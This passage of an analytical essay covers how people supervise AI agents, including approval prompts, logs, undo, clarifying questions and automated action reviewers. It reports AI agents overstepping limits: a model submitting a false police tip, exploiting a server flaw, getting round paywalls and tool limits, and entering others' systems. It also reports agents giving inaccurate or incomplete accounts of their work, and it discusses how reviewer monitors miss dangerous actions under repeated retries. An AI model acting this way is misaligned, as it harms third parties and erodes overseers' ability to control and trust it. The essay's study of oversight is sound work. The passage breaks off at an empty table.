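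Participants also felt they had lost some control. They were happy to let Operator fill in forms, but were frustrated when it chose among several reasonable products without asking. One wanted to see the top three choices and then decide. The recordings may have made this worse, because participants could not take over the mouse or tell Operator to pick something else, which users of the real product could do.

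On the other hand, the recordings made stopping much easier than it is in real life. Participants could pause before a purchase and nothing irreversible would happen. Suppose a real agent acts every three seconds and its supervisor needs five seconds to notice and understand a mistake. By then the agent has taken another step. The supervisor can still correct a wrong number in a form, but can't take back a sent message. A live view would give people much more control if the software delayed each irreversible action for a few seconds, as some email programs do so that users can cancel a message after clicking "Send".

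### Do experienced users keep watching?

Few people will watch an agent for long when nobody is observing them. Anthropic's February study of Claude Code suggests what they do instead. Full auto-approval rose with experience from about 20% to over 40% of sessions, but so did interruptions, from 5% of turns for people with around ten sessions to about 9% for experienced users.

Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting partly support this. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. That is hard to do without seeing what the agent was doing. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or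 doing too much. But 7% came from people who already had enough help to continue alone, and another 7% from people who wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they correct the agent in about 3% of their turns.

The increase in interruptions may have other causes. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input however closely anyone watches. It also notes that Claude Code's default settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. A new user who disliked a step could refuse it at the prompt. Some of the later interruptions may be the same objections, which people now had to raise by interrupting.

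Longer turns could also raise the interruption rate. If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting a turn, a turn twice as long gives two such chances, and the rate becomes 9.75% (1 − 0.95²). So if experienced users' turns were about twice as long, the whole increase could occur without anyone watching more closely. The typical turn stayed at around 45 seconds over the period, but that figure covers all users, not just experienced ones.

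The two trends might come from different people. Some experienced users may approve everything and rarely look, while others interrupt constantly. Averages for each level of experience can't rule this out.

I think active monitoring is probably part of the explanation, because so many interruptions contain corrections. But the interruption rate counts only the problems users acted on. If users interrupted nine turns in 100 and should have interrupted another nine, the rate would still be 9%. To find out how well users supervise, researchers would need to know how many mistakes the agent made.

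The figures also describe people who started out approving each action manually. Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, so many new users have never had to do this. Manual approval may have been tedious, but it may also have taught the earlier users what Claude tends to get wrong, and therefore when to interrupt.

### Reading the agent's own account

Someone who stops watching needs a way to catch up later, usually by reading text that the agent wrote. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors this way, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web, runs code and works with files. It displays its plan, a description of every action, summaries along the way and a series of screenshots.

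In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the standard display. Working with the agent, they got a pizza order wrong in one of nine completed attempts, a list of tuna recipes wrong in five of ten, and the savings from an aquarium's annual passes wrong in ten of twelve. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer.

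Magentic-UI had also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two participants realised this. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

The failed pizza order shows that a written log can be wrong. The log listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart in the browser contained only two. The participant believed the log, and reading it more carefully would not have revealed the error.

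Many participants found the full display long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three ways of summarising it. A flowchart showed the sequence of steps. A short text linked its statements to screenshots. A "specification" listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct and what the agent had assumed. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each design had its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the tasks could explain some of the difference.

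The participants' comments suggest that the flowchart did badly because a reasonable-looking process often led people to accept a wrong answer. A list of sensible steps shows little about how well the agent carried them out. The expense agent's flowchart might read "find hotel bill, check nightly cap, enter costs, submit claim" whether or not the agent had split the bill.

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to highlighted passages in the log and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four finished tasks with this interface and four with the original display. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

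| Result | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements overall | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence in wrong answers that people accepted (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts of wrong answers follow from the researchers' published averages. People found errors about 15% faster with the new interface but didn't find more of them. Their accuracy rose slightly, only because they judged correct answers better. With the original display, they had rejected two of those.

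Meanwhile, people became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. This could be dangerous, because confident people are probably less likely to check again before acting. With so few participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain and could be close to zero.

The green check marks are one likely cause. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but based them on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a check mark next to that requirement, and the clearer layout made the false report more convincing. The better approval prompts in Hossain and colleagues' study relied instead on a separate monitor that tracked where each file's contents had come from.

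The participants probably also checked more carefully than they would at home. They could use the browser freely, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

Even so, listing assumptions seems like a good idea, and participants liked it. If the expense agent wrote "assumed that the nightly cap applies to each bill separately", the employee would have a chance to object. But this works only if the agent recognises that it has made an assumption and reports it.

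### What the agent leaves out

One participant in the Magentic-UI studies said that the flowchart and the linked text didn't show what the agent had been unable to find, which made its answers look more certain than they were. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that in most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the recipes in the appetizer section, and a list of the steps it took wouldn't show that it had skipped one.

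An omission like this is harder to catch than a false statement. Suppose the hotel bill is missing from the inbox, so the expense agent takes the amount from the original booking and reports "Claim submitted, $1,140". Nothing in that report gives the employee a reason to find the bill and check the amount. The employee also can't tell whether the agent met no obstacles or just didn't mention them.

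This also makes it harder to judge whether agents are improving. A user who relies on summaries will see fewer problems whether the agent makes fewer mistakes or stops reporting them.

An agent can notice a problem and carry on. When Tang and colleagues tested agents without a supervisor, Claude 3.7 noticed a duplicate item in the shopping cart and went to the checkout anyway. Its written reasoning recorded this, but a summary consisting only of "Order placed" would omit it.

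Asking the agent afterwards doesn't reliably fill the gaps. Breunig (2026), in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage*, discusses a wave of complaints that Claude was secretly sabotaging people's machine-learning projects, and argues that a model's apology "isn't evidence of anything". This seems right, because a model that has just read an accusation can write a plausible confession whether or not the accusation is true. Operator didn't show its reasoning by default, so Tang and colleagues asked it for its reasons after each task. They acknowledge that such explanations may be rationalisations that don't reflect how the model made its decisions.

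Sometimes the agent may be unable to report the cause of a disappointing result. Breunig quotes Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which describes safeguards that limited its effectiveness at some AI development work and "will not be visible to the user". These included changing the user's prompt and altering the model's internal activity. Anthropic abandoned the secrecy after researchers criticised it. Until then, a user could have read everything the agent wrote about a poor result without learning that Anthropic had deliberately limited the model.

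The agent's account is still worth reading, because it can show the person where to look for evidence. When the agent reports that the cart contains three items, the person can open the cart and count them.

### Finding out later

A record can show what the agent did even if nobody was watching and the agent left it out of its summary. But somebody still has to review the record, which can take a long time.

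On 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page had a tip form, and Claude wrote in it that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the website gave no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions had forbidden logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms.

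Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police hadn't known about the tip. They then found it in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam, and nobody had passed it on to investigators. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

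The police therefore had a record of the tip from July onward, but it gave them no control. Even someone who had opened it would have seen an ordinary message from a member of the public.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this case and several others. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. In most cases, it found a way past an obstacle instead of stopping. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies.

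The company found "minimal real-world impact" in the cases it had identified, but for the false tip this was partly luck. If the site hadn't treated the message as spam, detectives could have spent weeks looking for a person who didn't exist, and a family might have heard there was a new witness.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company will restore access once it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In other words, Anthropic had extensive records of its agents' work but decided that recording wasn't enough.

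Problems can be difficult to find in the records of an agent's work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three, which the company disclosed in July. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic came across these only in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator.

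Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At one minute per transcript, a person working full time would have needed about 77 years to read the flagged ones.

Watching live might not have helped in these four cases. The evaluations were supposed to be simulations with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An observer who believed the evaluation was a simulation would have seen Claude break into a server and thought the test was going well.

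For someone using an agent at home, the main problem with discovering mistakes late is that fewer can be reversed. An employee who finds the split hotel bill that evening can withdraw the claim. Two months later, the finance department will have paid it, the backup that held the deleted receipts may be gone, and the employee will have to explain why nobody mentioned it sooner. Scheduled tasks make this worse because the agent can repeat the mistake. An agent that files one wrong claim a week will have filed 11 or 12 after 81 days.

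A shorter record would help people check the agent's work sooner. The expense task might take a hundred steps, but only a few affect anyone else, such as submitting the claim and emailing the hotel. A daily list of messages sent, forms submitted and files deleted would take a minute to read. Separate software would have to compile the list from a record of what happened, since the agent might leave something out. Recording actions is fairly easy when the agent sends email through a dedicated tool, but much harder when it clicks around the screen.

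## How often should an agent ask?

An employee who learns about the split hotel bill two months later would much rather have been asked about it at the time. But an agent that asks about every step uses up the time it should be saving, so designers need a way to tell which questions are worth the interruption.

Two years after Shneiderman and Maes's debate, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research treated whether to ask the user as a decision under uncertainty. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

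Each option has one value if the user wants the appointment and another if not. Horvitz puts these values on a scale from 0 to 1, and the program picks the option with the highest expected value. Suppose the values are as follows:

| | User wants an appointment | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fill it in | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If the probability that the user wants an appointment is q, filling in the appointment is worth q, asking is worth 0.8q + 0.7(1 − q), and doing nothing is worth 0.2q + (1 − q). Doing nothing is best when q is below 33%, asking is best between 33% and 78%, and filling it in is best above 78%. LookOut used two thresholds like these, and users could also set them directly.

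The thresholds depend on what the user is doing. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on other work, so the program should be more certain before opening one then. LookOut also waited longer after a long email, because people took more time to read it before scheduling anything.

### A rule for approval prompts

When an agent shows an approval prompt, the user has already asked for the task, and the uncertainty is about whether the next action is right. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the chance that the person catches the error when asked, and c the cost of interrupting them. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the person pays c every time and still misses some errors, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Asking is better when this is less than p × L, which simplifies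 to:

p × L × d > c

Suppose an action has a one-in-1,000 chance of losing the employee $2,000, and answering a prompt takes about a minute, which costs $0.50 at $30 an hour. If the employee always catches the error, asking saves $2.00 on average. If the employee's detection rate is 13.6%, the rate for professional testers in Anthropic's study, asking saves only $0.27, less than it costs. Asking breaks even at a detection rate of 25%.

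A better prompt can therefore make it worthwhile to ask in more cases. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people stopped 45% of unsafe requests when the prompt briefly described the action and 76% when it stated the consequence. In this example, the improvement would be worth about $0.62 per prompt, while the extra 17 seconds of reading would cost $0.14. People also refused about six more harmless requests in every hundred with the longer prompt. It would still be worth using unless each needless refusal cost more than about $8.

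The rule covers only questions that could stop a mistake. An agent may also need to ask what the user wants, and *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to decide when it should. The agent assigns a probability to each thing the user might mean and works out the best action to take now. It then estimates how much better its choice would be after each possible answer to a question. The average improvement is the value of the question, and the agent asks only if that value exceeds the burden on the user.

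An agent often doesn't need to ask when a cautious action is available. Suppose a user asks it to "clean up old branches", and there is an 80% chance that they mean only the local branches and a 20% chance that they also mean the ones on the server. Wrongly deleting the server's branches would cost $500, while wrongly leaving them would cost $5, because the user would have to make a second request. If the agent deletes only the local branches, the expected cost is $1 (20% of $5). Asking would therefore save at most $1, even though a wrong deletion would cost far more.

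Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to ask whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed level, which ignores the stakes. Being 90% sure is enough for guessing an animal, but probably not for diagnosing a disease. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar test and penalizes messages more if they exceed a word budget, so a long question has to be more useful than a short one to be worth asking.

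Both methods rely on the model's own probabilities, which is a weakness because a model that is confident in a wrong guess will calculate that asking is worthless.

### What an extra prompt does to the others

All of an agent's prompts draw on the same person's attention. Anthropic says users sometimes tune out repeated prompts. When this happens, each extra prompt lowers d for all the others.

Suppose an agent asks about ten important actions, each with an expected loss of $2.00, and the person catches half the errors. The prompts prevent $10 of expected loss. The designer then adds 40 prompts for minor actions, each with an expected loss of $0.02, and the detection rate drops to 40% for all prompts. The ten important prompts now prevent $8 and the 40 new ones prevent $0.32, so the person is less safe than before and has spent another $20 worth of time answering questions.

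So a new prompt has to be worth more than c plus the protection it takes away from the existing prompts. That loss of protection is hard to estimate because the evidence on how the number of prompts affects detection is mixed, but even a small effect could matter. In the example above, a drop of one percentage point in d would add $0.20 to the expected loss across the ten important actions, which is ten times the expected loss from a minor action.

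### When to check a long task

An early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so a long task also raises the question of when to check. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people supervise three existing agents on five tasks, including booking a trip, editing an image and playing a cooking game. Seven of the eight disliked having to wait until the end to check the work. When something had gone wrong, most people went through the same cycle:

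- **Confirm:** They compared the result with what they had asked for.
- **Diagnose:** If it was wrong, they went through the steps in order until they found the first error.
- **Correct:** They told the agent how to fix that step.
- **Redo:** They waited while the agent repeated that step and everything after it.

The researchers modelled this cycle to find the checkpoints that minimise expected time. They assumed that once a step goes wrong, every later result is wrong too, and that the user always recognises a wrong result.

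Let T[i,j] be the expected time to finish the task if the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the recursion is:

T[i,j] = confirm + P(i,j) × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [(m − i) × diagnose + correct + (j − m + 1) × redo + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j. P(i,j) is the chance that all these steps are right, and F(m) is the chance that step m is the first wrong one. V(j) is the expected time from step j to the end under the best schedule. It equals the smallest T[j,k] over all possible next checkpoints k.

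The user always pays for one confirmation. If the work is right, they continue from step j. If step m is the first error, they inspect m − i steps to find it, explain the correction, and wait for the agent to repeat steps m to j. After that they can be sure only of the work up to step m − 1. (In the full model, reliability and all the times can vary from step to step.)

The solver works backwards from the end of the task, where the remaining time is zero because the user always checks the finished task. It then moves back one step at a time to the start, comparing all the possible next checkpoints at each step and storing the quickest.

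A two-step task shows the trade-off. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of being done correctly, and confirming, diagnosing, or redoing a step each takes one unit of time. Correction time is the same under both schedules, so the example leaves it out.

Let x be the expected time left once the user has verified the first step. Confirming the second step takes 1 unit, and 20% of the time the user also has to diagnose an error (1 unit), wait for the redo (1 unit) and check again (x). So x = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 1 + x), which gives x = 1.75. If the user checks after each step, the first step has the same expected time as the second, so the total is 3.5.

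Let y be the expected time with a single check at the end. The first step has a 20% chance of being wrong, which means one diagnosis, two redone steps and another check of the whole task. The chance that only the second step is wrong is 16%, which means two diagnoses, one redone step and then x. So y = 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 2 + y) + 0.16 × (2 + 1 + 1.75), which gives y = 2.95, so checking only at the end is faster.

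If redoing a step takes longer, the answer changes:

| Cost of redoing a step | Check only at the end | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.95 | 3.5 |
| 3.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 5.95 | 5.5 |

How often an agent should ask depends just as much on how reliable its steps are. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step image-editing task and found that the model placed checks after nearly every step when each step was at most 70% reliable, and only at the end when each was 99% reliable. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, the model placed more of its checks there.

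### Does the schedule save time?

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. They did each type of task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

The model's checkpoints reduced the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds (13.54%). Thirty-nine of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them, and seven preferred to check at the end. Individual checks also took 38% less time, because people only had to think about the most recent steps.

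The extra checks cut task time by about 29% when the error came early, but by only about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they made tasks 4.5% slower.

The average probably overstates what people would save in everyday use, because every comparison between the two schedules used a task with a planted error. When nothing goes wrong, extra checks only take up time. Suppose they add 15 seconds to an error-free task and save 36 seconds on a task with an error. They would save time overall only if at least about 30% of tasks contained an error. That rate was realistic for the agents Zhou and colleagues had in mind, which they expected to complete only about a third of such tasks correctly, but it is high for newer agents doing routine work.

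The experiment also didn't include people who checked every step or at regular intervals. Zhou and colleagues compared other schedules only in simulation, where placing about the right number of checks at random did almost as well as the model. Choosing a sensible number of checks may therefore matter more than placing them optimally.

### What the timing model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is that users can miss errors when they review work. It assumes that a user who checks a step always knows whether the work so far is right, but in Zhou and colleagues' first study, people failed to identify an existing error in five of the 40 trials. In the two-step example, the agent's first attempt contains an error 36% of the time. If the user missed 40% of those errors at a final check, about 14% of tasks would end with a wrong result that the user believed was right. The model's calculations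 leave out these failures because they assume that every task eventually ends correctly.

The model also accounts only for time, so an email to the wrong hotel counts as a step the agent can redo in ten or twenty seconds, even though a stranger will still have the employee's itinerary. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

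The model also leaves out the time an agent spends waiting for someone to come back. Participants in the experiment were at their screens throughout, but an employee who has gone to lunch might not see a checkpoint for an hour. For someone who wants to leave the agent working, one badly timed check could delay the work by far more than the 36 seconds the schedule saved.

The timing model therefore works best for mistakes that only waste time, such as putting the wrong items in a shopping cart, while the rule p × L × d > c is more useful for the payment step.

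### What undo changes

If someone can easily reverse a mistake, L is much smaller. A programmer can restore an earlier version of a file in about a minute, so asking before each edit makes little sense when only one edit in 1,000 is wrong.

But being able to undo a mistake helps only if people notice it in time. Suppose the employee notices a $2,000 error in time 90% of the time, and reversing it costs $5. The expected loss from the error falls to about $205 (0.9 × $5 + 0.1 × $2,000). If the chance of error is one in 1,000, a perfect reviewer's approval would then be worth only about $0.20. If the employee notices in time only half the time, the expected loss is about $1,000, and perfect review is worth about $1.00.

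An early proposal to build agents around undo came from the University of California, Berkeley. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, argue that people often find it easier to judge a result than to check the code that will produce it. Their software runs an agent's actions and offers several ways to reverse them:

- For files, it can use Git, a version-control program, to restore an earlier state of a folder.
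- For databases, it can leave a change unfinished until the user either commits it or cancels it.
- For online services, it pairs an action with its opposite, such as deleting a Slack message that the agent has just sent.

These methods of undoing actions have limits. Git protects only the folder it tracks, and an unfinished database change can keep other people waiting. A language model may have to write the action that undoes the first one and can get it wrong, although GoEX can test it on a copy first for files and databases. A colleague may also read a Slack message before it is deleted.

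Patil and colleagues also suggest saving a local copy of an email before the agent deletes it, which would have let Summer Yue restore her inbox. For actions that nobody can undo, they suggest limiting access, such as letting the agent read email but not send it. They accept that judging results isn't always best. Tasting a cake may tell you more than reading the recipe, but an auditor's report is only as good as the process behind it. An expense claim falls between the two, since a total of $1,140 can look right even if the agent guessed one of the amounts.

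Designers can also postpone when an action becomes irreversible. The agent can save the claim as a draft, or put its emails in an outbox that sends them after 30 minutes. The employee can then review five emails together instead of answering five prompts at different times. A draft is safer because a delayed email goes out even if the employee forgets about it. But a delay is more practical when the message is urgent and the employee may be away.

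Snapshots, which save the state of files or settings before a change, give similar protection on the user's own machine. *Parallax* (2026) proposes taking one before every destructive action. It acknowledges that a snapshot can't recall sent emails or published messages, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems. Restoring an old snapshot may also wipe out useful work the employee has done since.

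A mistake is harder to undo once the agent has built on it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, distinguishes between reversing a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. If the expense agent saves the wrong nightly cap to its memory and uses it for three months, correcting the cap fixes future claims, but somebody still has to find every earlier claim that relied on it. That requires a record linking each action to the information behind it, which the survey found most systems lack.

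### How a few actions can carry most of the risk

Only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible in Anthropic's February study, which is little reassurance because the average action is a poor guide to where the harm comes from.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Eight are irreversible and would cost $2,000 each if wrong, while the other 992 would cost $5 each. The expected loss is $16 from the eight irreversible actions and about $5 from the rest, so 0.8% of the actions account for about three-quarters of the expected loss. At $0.50 per question, asking about all eight costs $4, which is worthwhile if the person catches more than a quarter of the errors. Asking about the other 992 would cost $496 to prevent at most about $5 of expected loss.

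Even if few actions are irreversible, a large share of tasks can also include one. If each action independently has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about 55% of 100-step tasks will include at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). In practice, these actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work. A coding task might have none, while almost every expense claim ends with a submission and perhaps an email.

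Anthropic's figure may also miss some irreversible harm, because the company couldn't reconstruct how individual tool calls combined into longer sequences. For example, copying a private email into a draft and changing who can open the draft are each easy to reverse, but together they could reveal a colleague's illness, which can't be undone.

### Does the agent ask at the right moments?

An agent has to recognise when it's missing information, such as whether a manager approved an expensive hotel, because a list of irreversible actions won't prompt it to ask. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. When it stopped in a separate sample of 500,000 turns, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons included clarifying a vague request (13%), requesting missing access (12%) and getting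 approval before acting (11%).

But an agent that asked at random every few minutes would also ask more questions during longer tasks, and Anthropic itself warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Researchers can test whether an agent asks for help when it should by hiding information that it needs. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) did this in 300 programming and database tasks. Each task had three to five missing details, ambiguous requests or contradictory instructions, and the agent could ask a simulated person for help. The models solved 75–89% of the tasks when they had all the information from the start, but only 4–24% when they had to work out what to ask.

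The success rates are low partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that resolves each of four gaps 60% of the time will resolve all four in only about 13% of tasks. The agents' questions are more informative. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.4's questions were just as relevant, but it resolved only 23% of the gaps because it seldom asked. On programming tasks, every model resolved less than 40% of the gaps.

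Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. Recognising a gap and stopping to ask seem to be separate skills. Agents can also carry on too long when the obstacle is a fault in their environment. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests whether coding agents keep making useless attempts, or resort to unsafe ones, after they have enough evidence that they can't get past the fault. It also tests whether they make the opposite mistake of handing back a problem they could have solved.

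Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model by rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant or repeated ones. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database work also improved its questions about programming.

An agent can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from tasks and supplied it at different points in the agent's work. In one set of tasks with unclear goals, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time without the missing information. Supplying it a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, almost as good as having it from the start. Supplying it halfway through raised success to only 44%, and supplying it later didn't help at all. Missing details about which data to use could wait longer, but they also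 helped less when supplied late.

In 300 sessions where models could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first questions from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 43% and 50% of the way through, far too late for questions about the goal. These are older models and some task groups were small, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

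An agent can't ask everything at the start, though. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude read the task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%, because many emerged only during the work. The expense agent should settle what the claim is for before it starts, but it can't ask about the nightly cap until it learns there is one.

Newer models still struggle to tell which questions matter. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 43 planning tasks in which a simulated person knew facts missing from the records. The researchers calculated whether each fact could change the best plan, so they didn't have to rely on opinions about which questions were useful. In one task, the agent had to plan rides for two vehicles. One vehicle's 10:00 return deadline changed the best plan, but the other's 10:40 deadline didn't.

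The three models that asked regularly discovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of similar facts that didn't. GPT-6.1 Sol did best overall, but its first plan was unworkable in 58% of tasks. On one group of larger problems, it asked about 11 questions per task and discovered only 37% of the facts that mattered. Asking more questions would take more of the user's time and might not help much.

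The test may underestimate how well agents would do in an office. The simulated person answered only questions about specific things, so an agent that asked "Is there anything else I should know?" learned nothing. A real employee might well have mentioned the manager's phone call.

On the other hand, real people can be less helpful than simulated ones when they reject something. In 79 sessions with human participants, 43% of replies to a wrong plan left out information the agent needed to correct it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. An approval prompt with only "Allow" and "Refuse" buttons makes this worse. An employee who refuses the expense claim because the agent left out the manager's approval needs somewhere to say so, or the agent may resubmit the claim with a different mistake.

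## Can an automated check replace the person's approval?

An automated reviewer can check fifty prompts without boredom affecting its decisions. It usually responds within seconds and works just as well at any hour. But its only evidence of what the employee wants is what the employee has written.

### How the check works

In Claude Code's auto mode, Codex's Auto-review and Cursor's Auto-review, most actions never reach the automated reviewer because a rule or a sandbox already covers them. Claude Code normally allows the agent to read a file, or edit one inside the project, without review. Codex does the same for anything that stays inside the sandbox.

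The reviewer judges the remaining actions by how much harm they could do and whether the user asked for them. Deleting a folder may be fine if the user named that folder, but not if the user asked for a spelling check. Anthropic instructs its reviewer to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Cursor's reviewer is more lenient when an action could do less harm.

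When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer alternative. An expense agent that can't upload receipts to a public file-sharing site might attach them to the claim instead. If the blocks continue, control returns to the person. Claude Code returns to approval prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex stops its current turn after three blocks in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

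These limits matter because every new attempt gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. Suppose the reviewer misses 17% of dangerous actions, each miss is independent, and the agent keeps proposing dangerous alternatives. The chance that one gets through before the third block is then 43% (1 − 0.83³). Without a limit, one would eventually get through. OpenAI also tells Codex not to use workarounds to achieve a blocked result.

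The companies differ on what the reviewer should read. Anthropic's reviewer reads mainly the user's messages and Claude's actions. Anthropic removes Claude's own messages so that they can't persuade the reviewer to approve something, and it removes the results of earlier actions because they may contain hostile text. The reviewer became worse at judging overeager actions when Anthropic put the removed material back, and it blocked things the user had plainly requested when Anthropic removed the user's messages as well.

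An automated reviewer that reads less is harder to mislead but also less well informed. Anthropic accepts, for example, that its reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. Codex's reviewer receives the results of earlier actions and the agent's visible updates, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Cursor's reviewer can open files, because a command to run a script doesn't show what the script does.

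### Where the 200-fold reduction comes from

In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these actions, which alone would have cut the interruptions to seven, about a 103-fold reduction. Codex found a safer route after four of the seven denials, so only three reached the user. This brought the reduction to 240-fold, in line with OpenAI's overall figure of "roughly 200x".

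The exact ratio is unreliable, since one more stop would lower it to 180 and one fewer would raise it to 360. It also measures only convenience, so a reviewer that approved everything would score best because it would never interrupt anyone.

Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. The rate in OpenAI's snapshot is about 1%, but the two products send different actions for review, so Cursor's reviewer isn't necessarily stricter. If a typical chat had ten reviewed actions, about a third of chats would contain a block. Only about 7% of chats interrupt the user, so the agent would usually be finding another way without the user's help. Before switching, some of Cursor's enterprise customers saw roughly 40% of actions blocked.

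### How often the reviewers are wrong

A reviewer can block a harmless action or miss a dangerous one, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Anthropic's first version, in March 2026, shows this trade-off. A fast first stage gave a yes-or-no answer and leaned towards blocking. It flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. A second stage reconsidered the flagged actions with written reasoning, which cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the share of overeager actions missed to 17%.

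One reason to accept that trade is that an 8.5% rate of false blocks would make long tasks tedious. Even at 0.4%, most blocks will be mistakes if dangerous actions are rare. If ten of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the reviewer would block about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If each block prompted a person, people would soon learn to ignore the prompts, because five out of six would be wrong. If the block goes to the agent instead, the agent can try something else, so a false block usually leads to one retry.

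The 17% comes from 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be harder for the reviewer to catch.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested the first version in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for work on servers and other infrastructure in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. The table compares their results with the companies' own.

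| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
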